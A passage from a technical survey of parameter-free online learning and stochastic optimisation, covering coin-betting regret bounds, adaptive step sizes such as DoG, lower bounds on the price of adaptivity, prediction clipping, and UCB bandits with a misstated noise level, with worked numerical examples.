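Regret_T(u) ≤ ‖u‖·√(T·ln(1 + 4T²‖u‖²/ε²)) + ε.

The user still chooses ε, but a poor choice has little effect on the bound because ε is inside the logarithm. At distance 10 and over 10,000 rounds, lowering ε from 1 to 0.001 raises the bound from about 4,900 to about 6,200. Lowering the distance guess in gradient descent from 1 to 0.001 would raise its bound from 5,050 to 5 million.

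Gradient descent fits the same argument. Zhang, Cutkosky and Paschalidis (2022), in *PDE-Based Optimal Strategy for Unconstrained Online Learning*, drop the rule against borrowing and show that gradient descent with step size η is a gambler with a guaranteed wealth of (η/2)·(S² − T). The conjugate of this function, u²/(2η) + ηT/2, is the usual gradient descent bound. This gambler's wealth grows only quadratically in S, so its regret grows quadratically with the distance to the answer. The KT gambler's wealth grows exponentially, so its regret grows only a little faster than linearly.

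### Testing the bound at four distances

Zhang and colleagues use this freedom to design better gamblers. They look for a function V(t, S) of the time and the sum of coins that can serve as the guaranteed wealth, and they bet half the difference between V(t, S + 1) and V(t, S − 1). In the limit of very short rounds and small coins, V must satisfy a form of the heat equation from physics, run backwards in time: its rate of change in t is minus half its second derivative in S. One solution is the quadratic behind gradient descent, and another is the exponential behind earlier parameter-free methods. A third solution, new to this problem, leads to the bound

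Regret_T(u) ≤ C√T + ‖u‖·√(2T)·[√(ln(1 + ‖u‖/C)) + 2],

where the user sets C and the gradients have norm at most 1. The next table sets C = 1 and T = 10,000 and compares this bound with gradient descent tuned for a distance of 1.

| True distance | Gradient descent tuned for distance 1 | Parameter-free bound | Gradient descent tuned for the true distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 501 | 100 |
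| 10 | 5,050 | 5,118 | 1,000 |
| 100 | about 500,000 | about 58,800 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | about 50 million | about 655,000 | 100,000 |

The parameter-free bound is between 5 and 7 times the tuned bound at every distance. Gradient descent has the better bound when the guess is good, and the two are about equal when the guess is too small by a factor of 10. A user who trusts a guess to within that factor therefore gains nothing from the parameter-free bound in this setting. At distance 1,000, the parameter-free bound is 655,000, which is still informative. Gradient descent's bound is 50 million, which guarantees nothing useful because a learner that never moved would have regret of at most 10 million.

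The new bound is weaker near the starting point. The KT gambler with ε = 1 can lose at most 1 against the origin, because it cannot lose more than it started with, while the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues may lose C√T, which is 100 here. If the starting point is a trusted setting of a machine, that difference could matter more than the regret against distant comparators. In exchange, T no longer appears inside the logarithm. This makes little difference over 10,000 rounds at distance 10, where the KT bound is about 4,900, but the advantage grows with the length of the run. Zhang and colleagues also prove that √2 is the best possible leading factor for algorithms that may lose C√T at the origin.

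Their experiments show the trade-off. With the loss |x − u*| over 500 rounds, the new algorithm had lower regret than the KT gambler unless u* was within about 1 of the starting point. Both approached a distant u* exponentially fast, but the new algorithm fell back much less after overshooting. On a regression task that predicted songs' release years from 90 audio features, it again did better when the best parameters were far from the origin.

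### Searching for the step size

Any online learner can also minimise one fixed function, as SGD does. The average of its predictions then has an expected error of at most its expected regret divided by T. But when the function is fixed, the user can also run gradient descent several times from the same point and compare the runs.

The comparison needs a test that uses only observed quantities. The ideal step size is the distance to the optimum, d₀, divided by √G, where G is the sum of the squared gradient norms during the run. Carmon and Hinder replace d₀ with r, the largest distance that the iterates moved from the starting point. With exact gradients, they look for a step size that satisfies

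η = r/√(3G).

Both r and G depend on η, so the user can check the equation only after a full run. The user can then draw either of two conclusions without knowing d₀. If η is below the right-hand side, the run stays within 3d₀ of its starting point. If the two sides are equal, the error is at most 2.6 times the bound for the ideal step size.

The loss |x − 10| with 10,000 steps shows how the search works. Every gradient has length 1, so √(3G) is about 173. A step size η of 0.0001 moves the iterate 1 in total, and the right-hand side is 0.0058, so η is too small. At 0.01 the run reaches the minimum, r is 10 and the right-hand side is 0.058, so η is still too small. At 0.1 the right-hand side is again about 0.058, so η is too large. The search then tries the geometric mean of the two ends, 0.032, which is too small, and next 0.056, which is slightly too small. The ends of the remaining interval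 differ by less than a factor of 2, so the search stops and returns 0.056, compared with an ideal step size of 0.1.

Because the search takes geometric means, each run halves the logarithm of the ratio between the two ends, so five runs reduce a ratio of 4 billion to 2. A grid with steps of a factor of 2 would need more than 30 runs. If the upper end is too low, the algorithm raises it to 16, then 65,536, then 2²⁵⁶ times the smallest step size. The search multiplies the number of gradients needed by a factor of log log(d₀), up to scaling. This factor is smaller than the logarithmic factor in any parameter-free regret bound, and the guarantee holds with high probability.

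When gradients are noisy, the user must also supply a smallest step size, a total budget of gradients, a failure probability and a bound L on the norm of the noisy gradients. The factor of 3 in the test also becomes much larger. For a million gradients and a failure probability of 1 per cent, it is above 26,000 under the published formula, which makes the accepted step size about 160 times smaller than r/√G. The guarantee has the right order, but few practitioners would use a step size this small.

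The method controls where its iterates go. Under its usual guarantee, the output is, with high probability, within six times the initial distance from the optimum. Carmon and Hinder suspect that regret-based methods cannot easily match this, because an online learner may have to fluctuate wildly to handle a difficult opponent, as when the KT gambler dropped from 12.4 to 1.3.

### A step size from distance over gradients

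Ivgi, Hinder and Carmon (2023), in *DoG is SGD's Best Friend*, remove the repeated runs. Their method, whose name stands for "distance over gradients", applies the same ratio at every step of a single run:

η_t = (largest distance from the start so far)/√(sum of squared gradient norms so far).

At the first step the distance is zero, so the user supplies a small initial movement, r_ε. On the loss |x − 10| with r_ε = 0.01, the first few positions are 0.01, 0.017, 0.027 and 0.04. The iterate passes 10 at the 28th step and reaches 11.6. From then on the distance in the numerator stays at 11.6 while the denominator keeps growing, so the step size falls to 0.116 by step 10,000, close to the tuned value of 0.1.

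For c between 0 and 1, a fixed step size equal to c times the ratio has an error of at most 1/(c(1 − c²)) times the tuned bound. This factor is 2.7 at c = 0.5 and becomes infinite at c = 1, the value DoG uses. Ivgi and colleagues chose c = 1 because the largest stable value should be the fastest. In their tests, values well above 1 made training diverge in six of eight cases. They also construct a noiseless convex problem on which the distance DoG travels grows like √t and eventually exceeds any multiple of the distance to the optimum.

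Their theorem therefore covers a slower variant, T-DoG. With high probability, T-DoG never moves further than 3d₀ from the start, and its error is within logarithmic factors of the optimum. It needs no global bound on the gradients, so it suits problems such as least squares, where no such bound exists. It does need the horizon, the failure probability, and a function that bounds the noisy gradient at each point. It also requires r_ε to be at most 3d₀, which nobody can check without knowing d₀. By the definitions of Zhao and colleagues, T-DoG is therefore only partially parameter-free.

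The condition caused trouble in practice. For image models, Ivgi and colleagues set r_ε to about 0.01 per cent of the norm of the initial weights, assuming that the optimum was further away than that. The assumption was wrong for language models, and DoG diverged in some cases until they made r_ε a hundred times smaller. But smaller values reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, an image classifier, when they trained it on the CIFAR-100 data set, apparently because of a component that rescales the network's internal signals.

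With these settings, DoG came close to carefully tuned SGD in 79 of 80 combinations of model and task, while tuning SGD separately for each combination took five to seven times as much computation. DoG was usually somewhat worse than tuned Adam. The convex theory gives no guarantee for these models, which are neural networks, and the theorem covers T-DoG rather than the DoG that was tested. Some models did worse when Ivgi and colleagues shrank the steps, which suggested to them that T-DoG would not work well in practice.

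### When the gradient bound is unknown as well

Coin betting depends on the coins staying between −1 and 1. As *Gradient-Only Online Convex Optimization with a Single Quadratic Leader* (2026) notes, standard versions ensure this by dividing the gradients by a known bound. If the bound is too small, the theorem no longer applies. In round 7 of the table, the gambler has bet 12.38 out of 14.44. A gradient of 3 instead of 1 would cost 37.1 and leave a debt of 22.7, so wealth would fall below its guaranteed positive minimum in a single round. If the bound is too large, the guarantee still holds but grows with the bound the user chose instead of the actual gradients.

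*Scale-free* algorithms do without this bound. Multiplying all the losses by a positive constant, as in converting pounds to pence, doesn't change their decisions. *Scale-Free Online Learning* (Orabona and Pál, 2016) presents SOLO FTRL, the first such algorithm with a useful regret bound on unbounded sets. In its simplest form, it predicts the negative sum of the past gradients divided by the square root of the sum of their squared norms, so any common factor cancels. The algorithm needs neither a gradient bound nor a horizon.

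It loses the ability to adapt to distance. After the first gradient, the prediction has length 1, whatever the problem. On the loss |x − 10|, the prediction in round t is √(t − 1), which reaches 10 in round 101, but reaching a minimum at 1,000 would take a million rounds. The method's regret bound grows with the square of ‖u‖, like that of gradient descent with a fixed guess. The user can rescale the *regulariser*, the term that keeps predictions near the origin, but that means guessing the distance again.

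Orabona and Pál asked whether one algorithm could be both scale-free and parameter-free. Cutkosky and Boahen showed in 2017 that any such algorithm must incur some penalty, and the penalties in early algorithms were exponential. *Artificial Constraints and Lipschitz Hints for Unconstrained Online Learning* (Cutkosky, 2019) reduced the penalty to about G‖u‖³, where G is the largest gradient norm.

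*Lipschitz and Comparator-Norm Adaptivity in Online Learning* (Mhammedi and Koolen, 2020) explains where the cube comes from when the horizon is known. Whenever a gradient is longer than all earlier ones, the learner shortens it to the length of the longest earlier one. In total, this adds at most G times the largest distance the learner may move to the regret. Confining the predictions to a region of size √T keeps that added regret near G√T. A comparator u outside the region has ‖u‖ greater than about √T, and failing to reach it adds at most G‖u‖ to the regret in each round. Over T rounds this adds up to at most G‖u‖T, which is at most about G‖u‖³ because T is less than about ‖u‖².

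Cutkosky and Mhammedi (2024), in *Fully Unconstrained Online Learning*, replace the hard limit with a small charge on the squared length of the prediction. The charge applies only in rounds where a gradient sets a new record, so it vanishes if the gradients never exceed an initial estimate. The penalty becomes

G²/γ + γ‖u‖², up to logarithmic factors,

where the user picks γ. Take G = γ = 1, T = 10,000 and a comparator at distance 1,000. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the cubic penalty is a billion, which is 100 times the 10 million that a learner would lose by never moving. The new penalty is a million, and the tuned bound is 100,000. At distance 10 the new penalty is about 100, compared with a tuned bound of 1,000. With γ = 1 and neither G nor ‖u‖ very small, the penalty dominates only when one of them is so large that even the tuned bound is roughly proportional to T.

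This algorithm is not scale-free. Multiplying all losses by 100 should multiply the regret by 100, but it multiplies the G² term by 10,000 unless the user also changes γ. The bound also contains the logarithm of the ratio between the largest gradient and h₁, the user's initial estimate of it, and this ratio can be arbitrarily large if the estimate is far too small. Mhammedi and Koolen remove such ratios by restarting whenever the largest gradient has grown too much relative to the first gradient. Their algorithm is scale-free but keeps the cubic penalty.

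More refined bounds are harder to achieve when neither the distance to the answer nor the gradient bound is known. *Parameter-free Algorithms for the Stochastically Extended Adversarial Model* (2025) studies data that mix random draws with an opponent's changes. Without a known gradient bound, its guarantee multiplies the terms for noise and change by ‖u‖². *Gradient-Variation Regret Bounds for Unconstrained Online Learning* (2026) looks for an efficient algorithm that adapts to both constants and has lower regret when the gradients change slowly.

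### What the user still supplies and cannot compute

"Parameter-free" thus refers to one constant, usually the distance, and the other inputs differ between methods.

| Method | Inputs that remain | Effect of a bad value |
|---|---|---|
| KT betting (Orabona and Pál) | Starting sum ε, gradient bound | A small ε costs a logarithm and a large one adds ε to the regret; too small a gradient bound voids the theorem |
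| Heat-equation betting (Zhang and colleagues) | C, gradient bound | A small C costs a logarithm and a large one adds C√T; too small a gradient bound voids the theorem |
| Step-size search (Carmon and Hinder) | Smallest step size, gradient budget, failure probability, bound on noisy gradients | Too large a smallest step size adds error; too small a gradient bound voids the theorem |
| T-DoG (Ivgi and colleagues) | Initial movement, horizon, failure probability, gradient bound at each point | An initial movement above 3d₀ voids the theorem |
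| SOLO FTRL (Orabona and Pál) | Scale of the regulariser | Regret grows with the square of the distance |
| Regularised betting (Cutkosky and Mhammedi) | ε, h₁, γ | Small ε or h₁ costs a logarithm; γ shifts the penalty between gradients and distance |

For choosing among experts, Orabona and Pál divide the sum of past coins by T/2 + t instead of t. This removes a log T term from the bound but again requires knowing the horizon T. They suggest the doubling trick for users who don't know T.

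Errors in most of these inputs do far less harm than errors in a step size. An initial scale that is wrong by a factor of a million increases the bound only modestly, so a user can enter a tiny value. But understating the gradient bound removes the guarantee, unless the user can enforce that bound by scaling the data.

The algorithm does not need the distance as an input, but the distance still appears in the bound and determines how long a user must wait for a guaranteed result. Suppose a user wants the average regret per round to fall below 0.1 and runs the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues with C = 1. The bound guarantees this after about 2,500 rounds if the best comparator is at distance 1, after 262,000 rounds at distance 10, and after 4.3 billion at distance 1,000. The algorithm runs identically in all three cases until the data differ, and the user cannot tell in advance which figure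 applies.

After a run, the user can compute a regret bound for any comparator u they name, or for all comparators within a distance D, because the inequality Regret_T(u) ≤ u·S_T − Wealth_T + ε contains only observed quantities apart from u. After the seven rounds in the first table, the bound is 48.94 for u = 10 and 4,999 for u = 1,000. To guarantee a single level of regret, however, the user still has to choose D, which the algorithm was designed not to require.

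## How much not knowing the constants must cost

The algorithms of the previous section lose a logarithmic factor when the distance is unknown, and can lose far more when the gradient bound is also unknown. Carmon and Hinder (2024), in *The Price of Adaptivity in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, prove that no algorithm can avoid much of this loss. In their setting, an algorithm receives T independent random samples of a convex function and outputs one point. Its *error* is the value of the average function at that point minus the minimum value.

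### The price of adaptivity

Suppose L bounds the gradients of every sample and R bounds the distance from the starting point to the minimum. An algorithm given both numbers can keep its error to about LR/√T, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Suppose instead that the user knows only that L lies between 1 and ℓ, and R between 1 and ρ. For each pair of values in these ranges, we can compare the worst error of an algorithm given only the ranges with the best error achievable when L and R are known. The *price of adaptivity* is the largest ratio of the first error to the second.

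A price of 1 would mean that not knowing the constants does not worsen the guarantee. An algorithm that returns its starting point without looking at any data has an error of at most LR, so its price is about √T, or 100 for 10,000 samples. SGD with a fixed step size has a price of order √(ρℓ). Its ideal step size is proportional to R/L, which can lie anywhere from 1/ℓ to ρ, so even the best compromise can be too large or too small by a factor of √(ρℓ).

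The table compares Carmon and Hinder's lower bounds with what the best known algorithms achieve, omitting constant factors and holding the failure probability fixed. The price of adaptivity never needs to exceed √T, because an algorithm can always return its starting point.

| Unknown | Assumption on gradients | Error | Price at least | Best known price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Every gradient bounded | Average | √(log ρ) | √(log ρ) |
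| Distance | Every gradient bounded | Median | √(log log ρ) | log log(ρT) |
| Distance and gradient bound | Every gradient bounded | Median | min(ρ, ℓ)/√T | 1 + min(ρ, ℓ)/√T, up to logarithms |
| Distance and gradient bound | Mean square bounded | Median | min(ρ, ℓ) | min(ρ, ℓ), up to logarithms |

McMahan and Orabona's 2014 online algorithm matches the penalty in the top row, and the step-size search from the previous section matches the log log(ρT) penalty in the row below. When both constants are unknown and every gradient is bounded, the same search has a penalty of about 1 + ℓ/√T. Cutkosky's 2019 algorithm has a penalty of about 1 + ρ/√T if the user supplies ρ, so a user who knows both ranges can choose the algorithm with the smaller penalty.

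Knowing one of the constants helps a lot. If the distance is known, an adaptive form of SGD has a penalty that does not depend on ℓ. The lower bounds hold even for algorithms that are given both ρ and ℓ, although most parameter-free algorithms do not use both.

### Two problems that produce the same data

The lower bound for two unknown constants comes from a pair of problems on the number line, both with a starting point of 0. In the *far* problem, every sample is the same gentle function, α|x − ρ|, with a slope α of at most 1. Its minimum is at ρ. In the *near* problem, most samples are that same gentle function, but with probability λ/T a sample is the steep function (2αT/λ)·|x|. The average function is then

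(1 − λ/T)·α|x − ρ| + 2α|x|.

Moving right from 0 lowers the first term at a rate of at most α and raises the second at a rate of 2α. So the minimum is at 0, and the error at any point x is at least α|x|.

In the near problem, the chance that no steep sample appears in T draws is (1 − λ/T)^T, or about e^(−λ). In that case the data are identical to those of the far problem, so the algorithm cannot distinguish the two problems. Its error is then at least αρ/2 in one of them, the far problem if it outputs ρ/2 or less and the near problem if it outputs more.

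The algorithm may randomise, so let q be the probability that it outputs ρ/2 or less after seeing only gentle samples. In the far problem, its error is at least αρ/2 with probability at least q. In the near problem, its error is at least that large with probability at least (1 − q) times the chance of seeing no steep sample. Suppose the user wants a guarantee with failure probability δ, where δ is below one third. Carmon and Hinder set λ to the base-4 logarithm of 1/(2δ), which makes the chance of seeing no steep sample at least 2δ. If q is at least δ, the algorithm fails too often in the far problem. If q is smaller than δ, then 1 − q is above one half, so the algorithm fails too often in the near problem.

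The last step compares this error with what known constants would allow. Write m for the smaller of ρ and ℓ, and set α = λm/(2T), assuming this is at most 1. The steep slope 2αT/λ then equals m, which is within the permitted range. The far problem has gradients of at most 1 and a minimum at distance ρ, so its tuned error is about ρ/√T. The near problem has gradients of at most m and a minimum within distance 1, so its tuned error is about m/√T, which is no larger. Dividing αρ/2 by either figure gives a ratio of at least

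α√T/2 = λm/(4√T).

The tuned error also contains a factor of √(log(1/δ)) when the guarantee must hold with probability 1 − δ. Since λ is proportional to log(1/δ), the final lower bound is of order m·√(log(1/δ))/√T.

Suppose there are 10,000 samples, with ρ = ℓ = 2,000 and λ = 1, and the gentle function is 0.1·|x − 2,000|. In the near problem, on average one sample in 10,000 is 2,000·|x|, and there is a 37 per cent chance that no such sample appears. An algorithm that stays at 0 has an error of 200 in the far problem, and one that goes to 2,000 has an error of 200 in the near problem. The halfway point, 1,000, has an error of 100 in both. With known constants, the guaranteed average error is 20 in either problem, so even the best compromise has five times that error.

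Knowing either constant would be enough to decide how far to move. A user who knows that gradients never exceed 1 can rule out the steep function and go to 2,000, and one who knows that the minimum lies within distance 1 can stay near 0. In 37 per cent of runs on the near problem, however, the data support neither conclusion.

The ratio depends heavily on the size of the ranges. With ρ = ℓ = 200 it is 0.5, so this argument does not establish a penalty. With ρ = ℓ = 20,000 it is 50, which is half the penalty for never moving. Once both uncertainties are of order T, useful adaptation is impossible. Longer runs lower the ratio if the ranges stay fixed. For ρ = ℓ = 2,000, it falls to 1 at 250,000 samples.

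### When single gradients can be very large

Longer runs do not help if L bounds only the root mean square of the gradients, because rare gradients can then be much larger than L. We can show this with the same pair of problems, but with a much steeper steep function. Its mean-square gradient in the near problem is at most 5α²T/λ, so we can take α = m·√(λ/(5T)).

With 10,000 samples again, λ = 1 and ρ = ℓ = 100, the gentle slope is now 0.447 and the steep slope is 8,944, but the root mean square is only about 89. Any output has an error of at least 22 in one of the two problems, compared with about 1 when the constants are known. The ratio of 22 is the same for every T above 2,000. If each individual gradient had to stay below 100, the ratio would be 0.25 at 10,000 samples and would keep falling with more samples.

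When the constants are known, large rare gradients make almost no difference. Carmon and Hinder prove that SGD reaches the usual rate if it shortens every gradient longer than about L√T. That threshold contains L, and the step size also depends on R, so a user who knows neither cannot use this method.

### The cost of an unknown distance alone

If the gradient bound is known, not knowing the other constants increases the error much less. Carmon and Hinder derive their bound on the average error using a slightly biased coin, which decides whether each sample is |x| or |x − ρ|. The minimum is at 0 if |x| is more common and at ρ if |x − ρ| is. For ρ = 1,000,000 and 10,000 samples, the proof uses coins that select |x| 50.7 or 49.3 per cent of the time.

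Choosing the wrong side of ρ/2 causes an error of at least ερ/2, whether the minimum is near or far. The tuned error is about 1/√T when the minimum is near and ρ/√T when it is far, so going far by mistake is ρ times as bad, relative to the tuned error, as staying near by mistake. To keep the ratio of its error to the tuned error low, an algorithm can go far by mistake with a probability of only about 1/ρ, and evidence that strong requires about log(ρ)/ε² tosses. If ε is about √(log(ρ)/(8T)), then T tosses are too few, and the ratio is of order ε√T, or √(log ρ).

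This result describes how the penalty for not knowing the constants grows and is not meant to give usable numbers. The constant in the proof is 1/32, so the stated bound exceeds 1 only when ρ is above roughly 10⁴⁴⁴.

The size of rare failures does not affect the median error, and the difficulty lies in locating the minimum. Carmon and Hinder place it at one of the distances 1, e, e² and so on up to ρ, which gives about log ρ candidates. Each gradient gives a slightly biased hint about whether the minimum lies further out. Searching among n candidates takes about log(n)/ε² hints of bias ε, so with n = log ρ the number of gradients needed grows as log log ρ. Going from ρ = 10⁶ to ρ = 10¹² raises √(log ρ) from 3.7 to 5.3, but √(log log ρ) only from 1.6 to 1.8. The proof covers algorithms that compute a single gradient per sample. An algorithm that could inspect whole sample functions would find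 the minimum as soon as it received one with a kink there. Whether the bound extends to such algorithms is an open problem.

The penalty for not knowing the constants is smaller for a high-probability guarantee than for a guarantee on the average. This is unusual, because high-probability guarantees are normally stronger. It happens because the user must choose δ before the run, and the algorithm's settings depend on it. The guarantee places no limit on the error in the remaining fraction δ of runs, and a few enormous errors can dominate the average. The smaller penalty can therefore mislead a user who cares about the worst runs.

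### Impossibility results from other settings

In 2024, Attia and Koren's *How Free Is Parameter-Free Stochastic Optimization?* and Khaled and Jin's *Tuning-Free Stochastic Optimization* independently reached similar conclusions. Both examine whether an algorithm can match tuned SGD up to powers of logarithms when every problem constant is uncertain. Khaled and Jin call such an algorithm *tuning-free*. According to Carmon and Hinder, both papers prove that tuning-free algorithms do not generally exist for stochastic convex optimisation, with lower bounds similar to min(ρ, ℓ)/√T. Neither treats the case of large rare gradients, but both cover smooth and non-convex functions and identify extra assumptions under which tuning-free methods do exist.

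For non-convex functions, Attia and Koren found a method that comes within logarithmic factors of tuned SGD. Part of the difference is probably that the goal is easier, since non-convex guarantees only ensure a small gradient. At the point 1,000 in the numerical case above, the average function has a slope of about 0.1 in both problems, which looks almost optimal, yet the error in function value is 100. A small slope over a long distance adds up to a large error, and the algorithm is not given that distance.

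An older lower bound for online learning, from Orabona in 2013, applies to learners whose regret against the starting point never exceeds a fixed amount. For some comparator at distance ρ and some sequence of gradients of norm 1, such a learner has regret of at least order ρ√(T log ρ). This is the counterpart of the coin result, and it is why coin-betting algorithms cannot avoid the logarithm in their regret.

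The added regret is larger if the gradient bound is also unknown. Cutkosky and Boahen proved in 2017 that if regret is allowed to grow only about linearly with the comparator's distance, the additional penalty can be exponential. A learner's predictions must grow very fast to reach distant comparators quickly, as the KT gambler's did, and the further they have moved, the more loss a single unexpectedly large gradient can cause.

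A learner can avoid the exponential penalty by accepting a worse dependence on the distance ‖u‖. Mhammedi and Koolen prove that if a learner has no gradient bound and keeps its regret to order √T, it must still have a penalty of about L‖u‖³, where L is the largest gradient norm. Cutkosky and Mhammedi's penalty of G²/γ + γ‖u‖² does not contradict this, because its first term grows with the square of the gradient norm G and can exceed order G√T.

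The cubic penalty, divided by T, is ‖u‖²/√T times the tuned error L‖u‖/√T. For stochastic optimisation without a supplied ρ, the best known ratio to the tuned error has the same form, ρ²/√T, when the method must also handle an arbitrarily large gradient bound. With ρ = 100 and 10,000 samples, this ratio is 100, compared with the 1 that is possible when the user supplies ρ.

### Clipping the model's predictions

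The proof with the near and far problems relies on a rare sample that can cause unlimited damage. Kreisler, Carmon and Hinder (2026), in *Clipping the Price of Adaptivity at the Tail*, remove that possibility for many learning problems. They assume that each sample function consists of a model, which turns the parameters x into a prediction, and a loss that changes by no more than the prediction does. Absolute error is one such loss. The algorithm may then alter the prediction before passing it to the loss.

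The numerical case fits this structure. For a gentle sample, the model predicts 0.1x and the correct answer is 200. For a steep sample, it predicts 2,000x and the correct answer is 0. A learner that has seen only gentle samples chooses x = 2,000. The model then predicts 4 million on a steep sample. Such samples add 400 to the average loss in the near problem.

Kreisler and colleagues clip each prediction so that it stays within a distance c of the prediction at the starting point. Let c be 200, the largest deviation in the data. In the near problem, clipping reduces the loss on a steep sample from 4 million to 200, which brings the average loss to 0.02. The best unclipped parameter, x = 0, has an average loss of about 200. Clipping changes nothing in the far problem, so the learner no longer needs information about which problem it faces.

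The practical version of the method runs SGD for a grid of distances and gradient bounds, each value double the last. If each constant is uncertain by a factor of a million, the grid has 21 values for each, or 441 runs in total, which can all use the same training samples. The method then uses N fresh samples to compare the results at several clipping levels. For each candidate, it measures how much the average loss changes relative to the starting point and attaches a margin of

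√(2v·Λ/N) + 14c·Λ/(3(N − 1)), with Λ = ln(16a/δ).

Here v is the observed variance of the change in loss, and a is the number of runs multiplied by a small correction for the choice of clipping level. With high probability, every candidate's true change in average loss lies within its margin of the observed change. The method favors candidates with both a small loss and a small margin.

The user can compute this margin because it contains neither L nor R. Suppose x = 2,000 with c = 200 is one of the candidates, the smallest gradient bound in the grid is 0.1, and none of 10,000 fresh samples is steep. With 441 runs and δ = 0.01, the margin is about 1.3. The observed loss falls by 200, so the user can certify a true improvement of at least 198.7 over the starting point. This bound is correct in both problems. Without clipping, a single unseen sample could have cancelled the improvement.

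The chosen candidate's error is within logarithmic factors of LR/√N, even if L bounds only the root mean square of the model's gradients. A second method needs no ranges for the constants and matches the known-constant rate without the extra logarithms, but it requires every sample's gradients to be bounded. Some of its steps, such as finding the model's Lipschitz constant on each sample, may also be computationally infeasible.

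Clipping helps only when we care about the predictions rather than x itself. If x is the setting of a machine, there is no separate output to clip, and the original lower bound still applies. The clipped model is also still wrong on steep samples, predicting 200 instead of 0. The guarantee limits how much such mistakes add to the average loss, but that may not be enough if a single wrong prediction can cause an accident.

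### Computing the search range

A grid search normally needs a range that contains the right value, but the user cannot check whether a given range does. Zhao and colleagues therefore classify the grid searches of Attia and Koren and of Khaled and Jin as only partially parameter-free. Their own method, GRASP, is fully parameter-free because it computes the range itself.

A guarantee has no value once it is worse than the error at the starting point. For a smooth convex function with exact gradients, the target error is about H·d²/T², where H is the smoothness constant and d is the distance to the minimum. The error at the starting point is at most g·d, where g is the length of the gradient there. If d exceeds g·T²/H, the target is larger than g·d, so the starting point already meets it. The search therefore never needs to consider distances above g·T²/H.

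H is unknown, so the user replaces it with any small positive number. If that number is larger than H, it replaces H in the guarantee, but the theorem still holds. With g = 1, 10,000 steps and a substitute of 0.001, the largest distance to try is 10¹¹. Starting from 0.001 and doubling each time, the search covers the range in 47 runs. A very cautious choice of inputs therefore increases the number of runs only logarithmically.

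For non-convex functions, GRASP comes within logarithmic factors of tuned SGD without being given the smoothness constant, the initial gap in function value or the noise level. The result also assumes that the function is smooth and that the noise in each gradient never exceeds some finite bound, which the user doesn't need to know.

For stochastic convex problems, GRASP selects the best run by comparing noisy function values, so its theorem also assumes that the noise in these values never exceeds a constant σ. This adds a term of about σ/√T, up to logarithms, to the guarantee. The assumption rules out the near problem, where the noise in the function values grows without limit as x moves away from 0. Even if the search stopped at x = 2,000, a steep sample's value would differ from the average by about 4 million. With 10,000 samples, the added term would be at least 40,000, while the error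 at the starting point is at most 200. GRASP therefore avoids the impossibility result by including the constant σ in its bound.

Another version of GRASP adapts to functions that may not be smooth. It needs a lower bound on the function's minimum. This is usually easy to supply, because many common losses are never negative, so the user can enter zero.

Zhao and colleagues tested GRASP on CIFAR-10 image classification with a budget of 10,000 steps. They varied the small inputs between 0.001 and 0.1 and compared the results with a tuned method that used the whole budget. When they trained the full network, GRASP's gradient norm was 11 to 23 per cent higher than tuned SGD's. When they trained only the last layer, which is a convex problem, its loss was 9 to 16 per cent higher than the tuned method's. The experiments test the search more than the guarantee, because the best run was selected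 by its recent training record instead of the fresh samples that the theorem requires.

### Measuring curvature during the run

The price of adaptivity comes largely from noise. Carmon and Hinder note that with exact gradients and a smooth convex function, the price of adaptivity for existing line-search methods approaches 1 as the run gets longer. *Stochastic Auto-conditioned Fast Gradient Methods with Optimal Rates* (Ji and Lan, 2026) extends a related approach to noisy gradients. Its method estimates the curvature between successive points and uses that estimate to set the next step size.

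The estimate is the squared change in the gradient, divided by twice the gap between the function and its tangent. For the quadratic Hx²/2, with exact gradients and a move of length d, the gradient changes by H·d and the gap is H·d²/2, so the estimate equals H. The step size after step k is at most k/(16·estimate) and can grow by at most a factor of (k + 1)/k per step. The steps therefore become shorter where curvature is high, which prevents the exponential growth that can occur in SGD when H is unknown. The update and each part of the estimate use fresh batches of samples so that their errors don't reinforce one another.

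Ji and Lan remove the unknown constants one at a time. Their basic theorem does not require the smoothness constant but still requires the horizon and the noise variances. They remove the horizon by adding a term that pulls each step slightly towards the starting point, then replace the variances with estimates from additional batches. In each case, the error after N steps shrinks as 1/N², and the number of samples needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε². Both rates are the best possible in N and ε.

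The price of adaptivity also includes constant factors, so these rates don't show that it is small. The user must choose v₀, a reference value for how much the curvature estimate varies between samples. If the largest true variance is 10,000 times v₀, the bound on the number of steps grows by a factor of 100, and the main term in the number of samples can grow by a factor of 100 million. A large v₀ avoids this but makes the batches larger. The user also chooses a reference distance, which affects the batch sizes in a similar way. The method converges for any positive choice, but its speed depends on the unknown distance to the minimum. Ji and Lan suggest that a further technique could remove this dependence, but they leave it to future work.

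The extra assumptions are that each sampled function is smooth, as well as their average, and that the variances of the gradients and of the curvature estimate are finite. When the method estimates the variances, its guarantee holds only if every estimate is at least as large as the true value. A rare steep sample can make an estimate too small, because it may contribute most of the variance without appearing in a small batch. Ji and Lan therefore add a bound on the fourth moment, which limits how much of the variance can come from rare samples. With that bound, batches whose size grows only logarithmically with N make all the estimates large enough with high probability. The user cannot confirm the bound from the same batches, because a distribution that violates it can produce the same data.

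## Bandit algorithms told the wrong noise level or norm

A bandit algorithm observes only the reward of the option it picks, whereas in stochastic optimisation a new sample arrives every round whatever the algorithm does. If a misstated constant makes a bandit algorithm abandon an option, it stops collecting the data that could reveal the mistake, as happened to OFUL when S was too small. The basic bandit problem has K options, each with its own unknown reward distribution, and the comparator is the option with the highest average reward.

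### How the noise level sets the width

The upper-confidence rule (UCB) gives each option an index and plays the option with the highest one. If the algorithm has played an option n times by round t and its rewards average μ̂, the index is

μ̂ + σ·√(2·ln t / n).

Here σ² is the reward variance that the user assumes. For rewards that are not Gaussian, σ² is usually a *variance proxy*, meaning the noise has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance σ². The added term shrinks as the algorithm plays the option and grows slowly while it doesn't, so the algorithm normally tries a neglected option again.

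If an option's average reward is Δ below the best, the rule plays it about 2σ²·ln T/Δ² times. With σ = 1, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, that is about 2,760 plays and a regret of about 276. For Gaussian rewards with a known variance, no algorithm that performs acceptably on every problem can do better in the long run. Overstating the variance by a factor of 4 multiplies the regret by 4. Understating it reduces the number of times the rule plays the worse option in a typical run, but makes disastrous runs much more likely.

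### A bad start that lasts

Suppose the better of two options has an average reward of 0.1, the other has an average of 0, and the user enters σ = 1. If the algorithm plays the better option once and receives reward r, that option's index is then r + √(2·ln t), which reaches only r + 5.26 by round one million. If r is below −5.26, the index stays below 0 for all of those rounds, while the other option's index settles close to 0. The algorithm therefore doesn't return to the better option in the first million rounds, and its regret is about 100,000.

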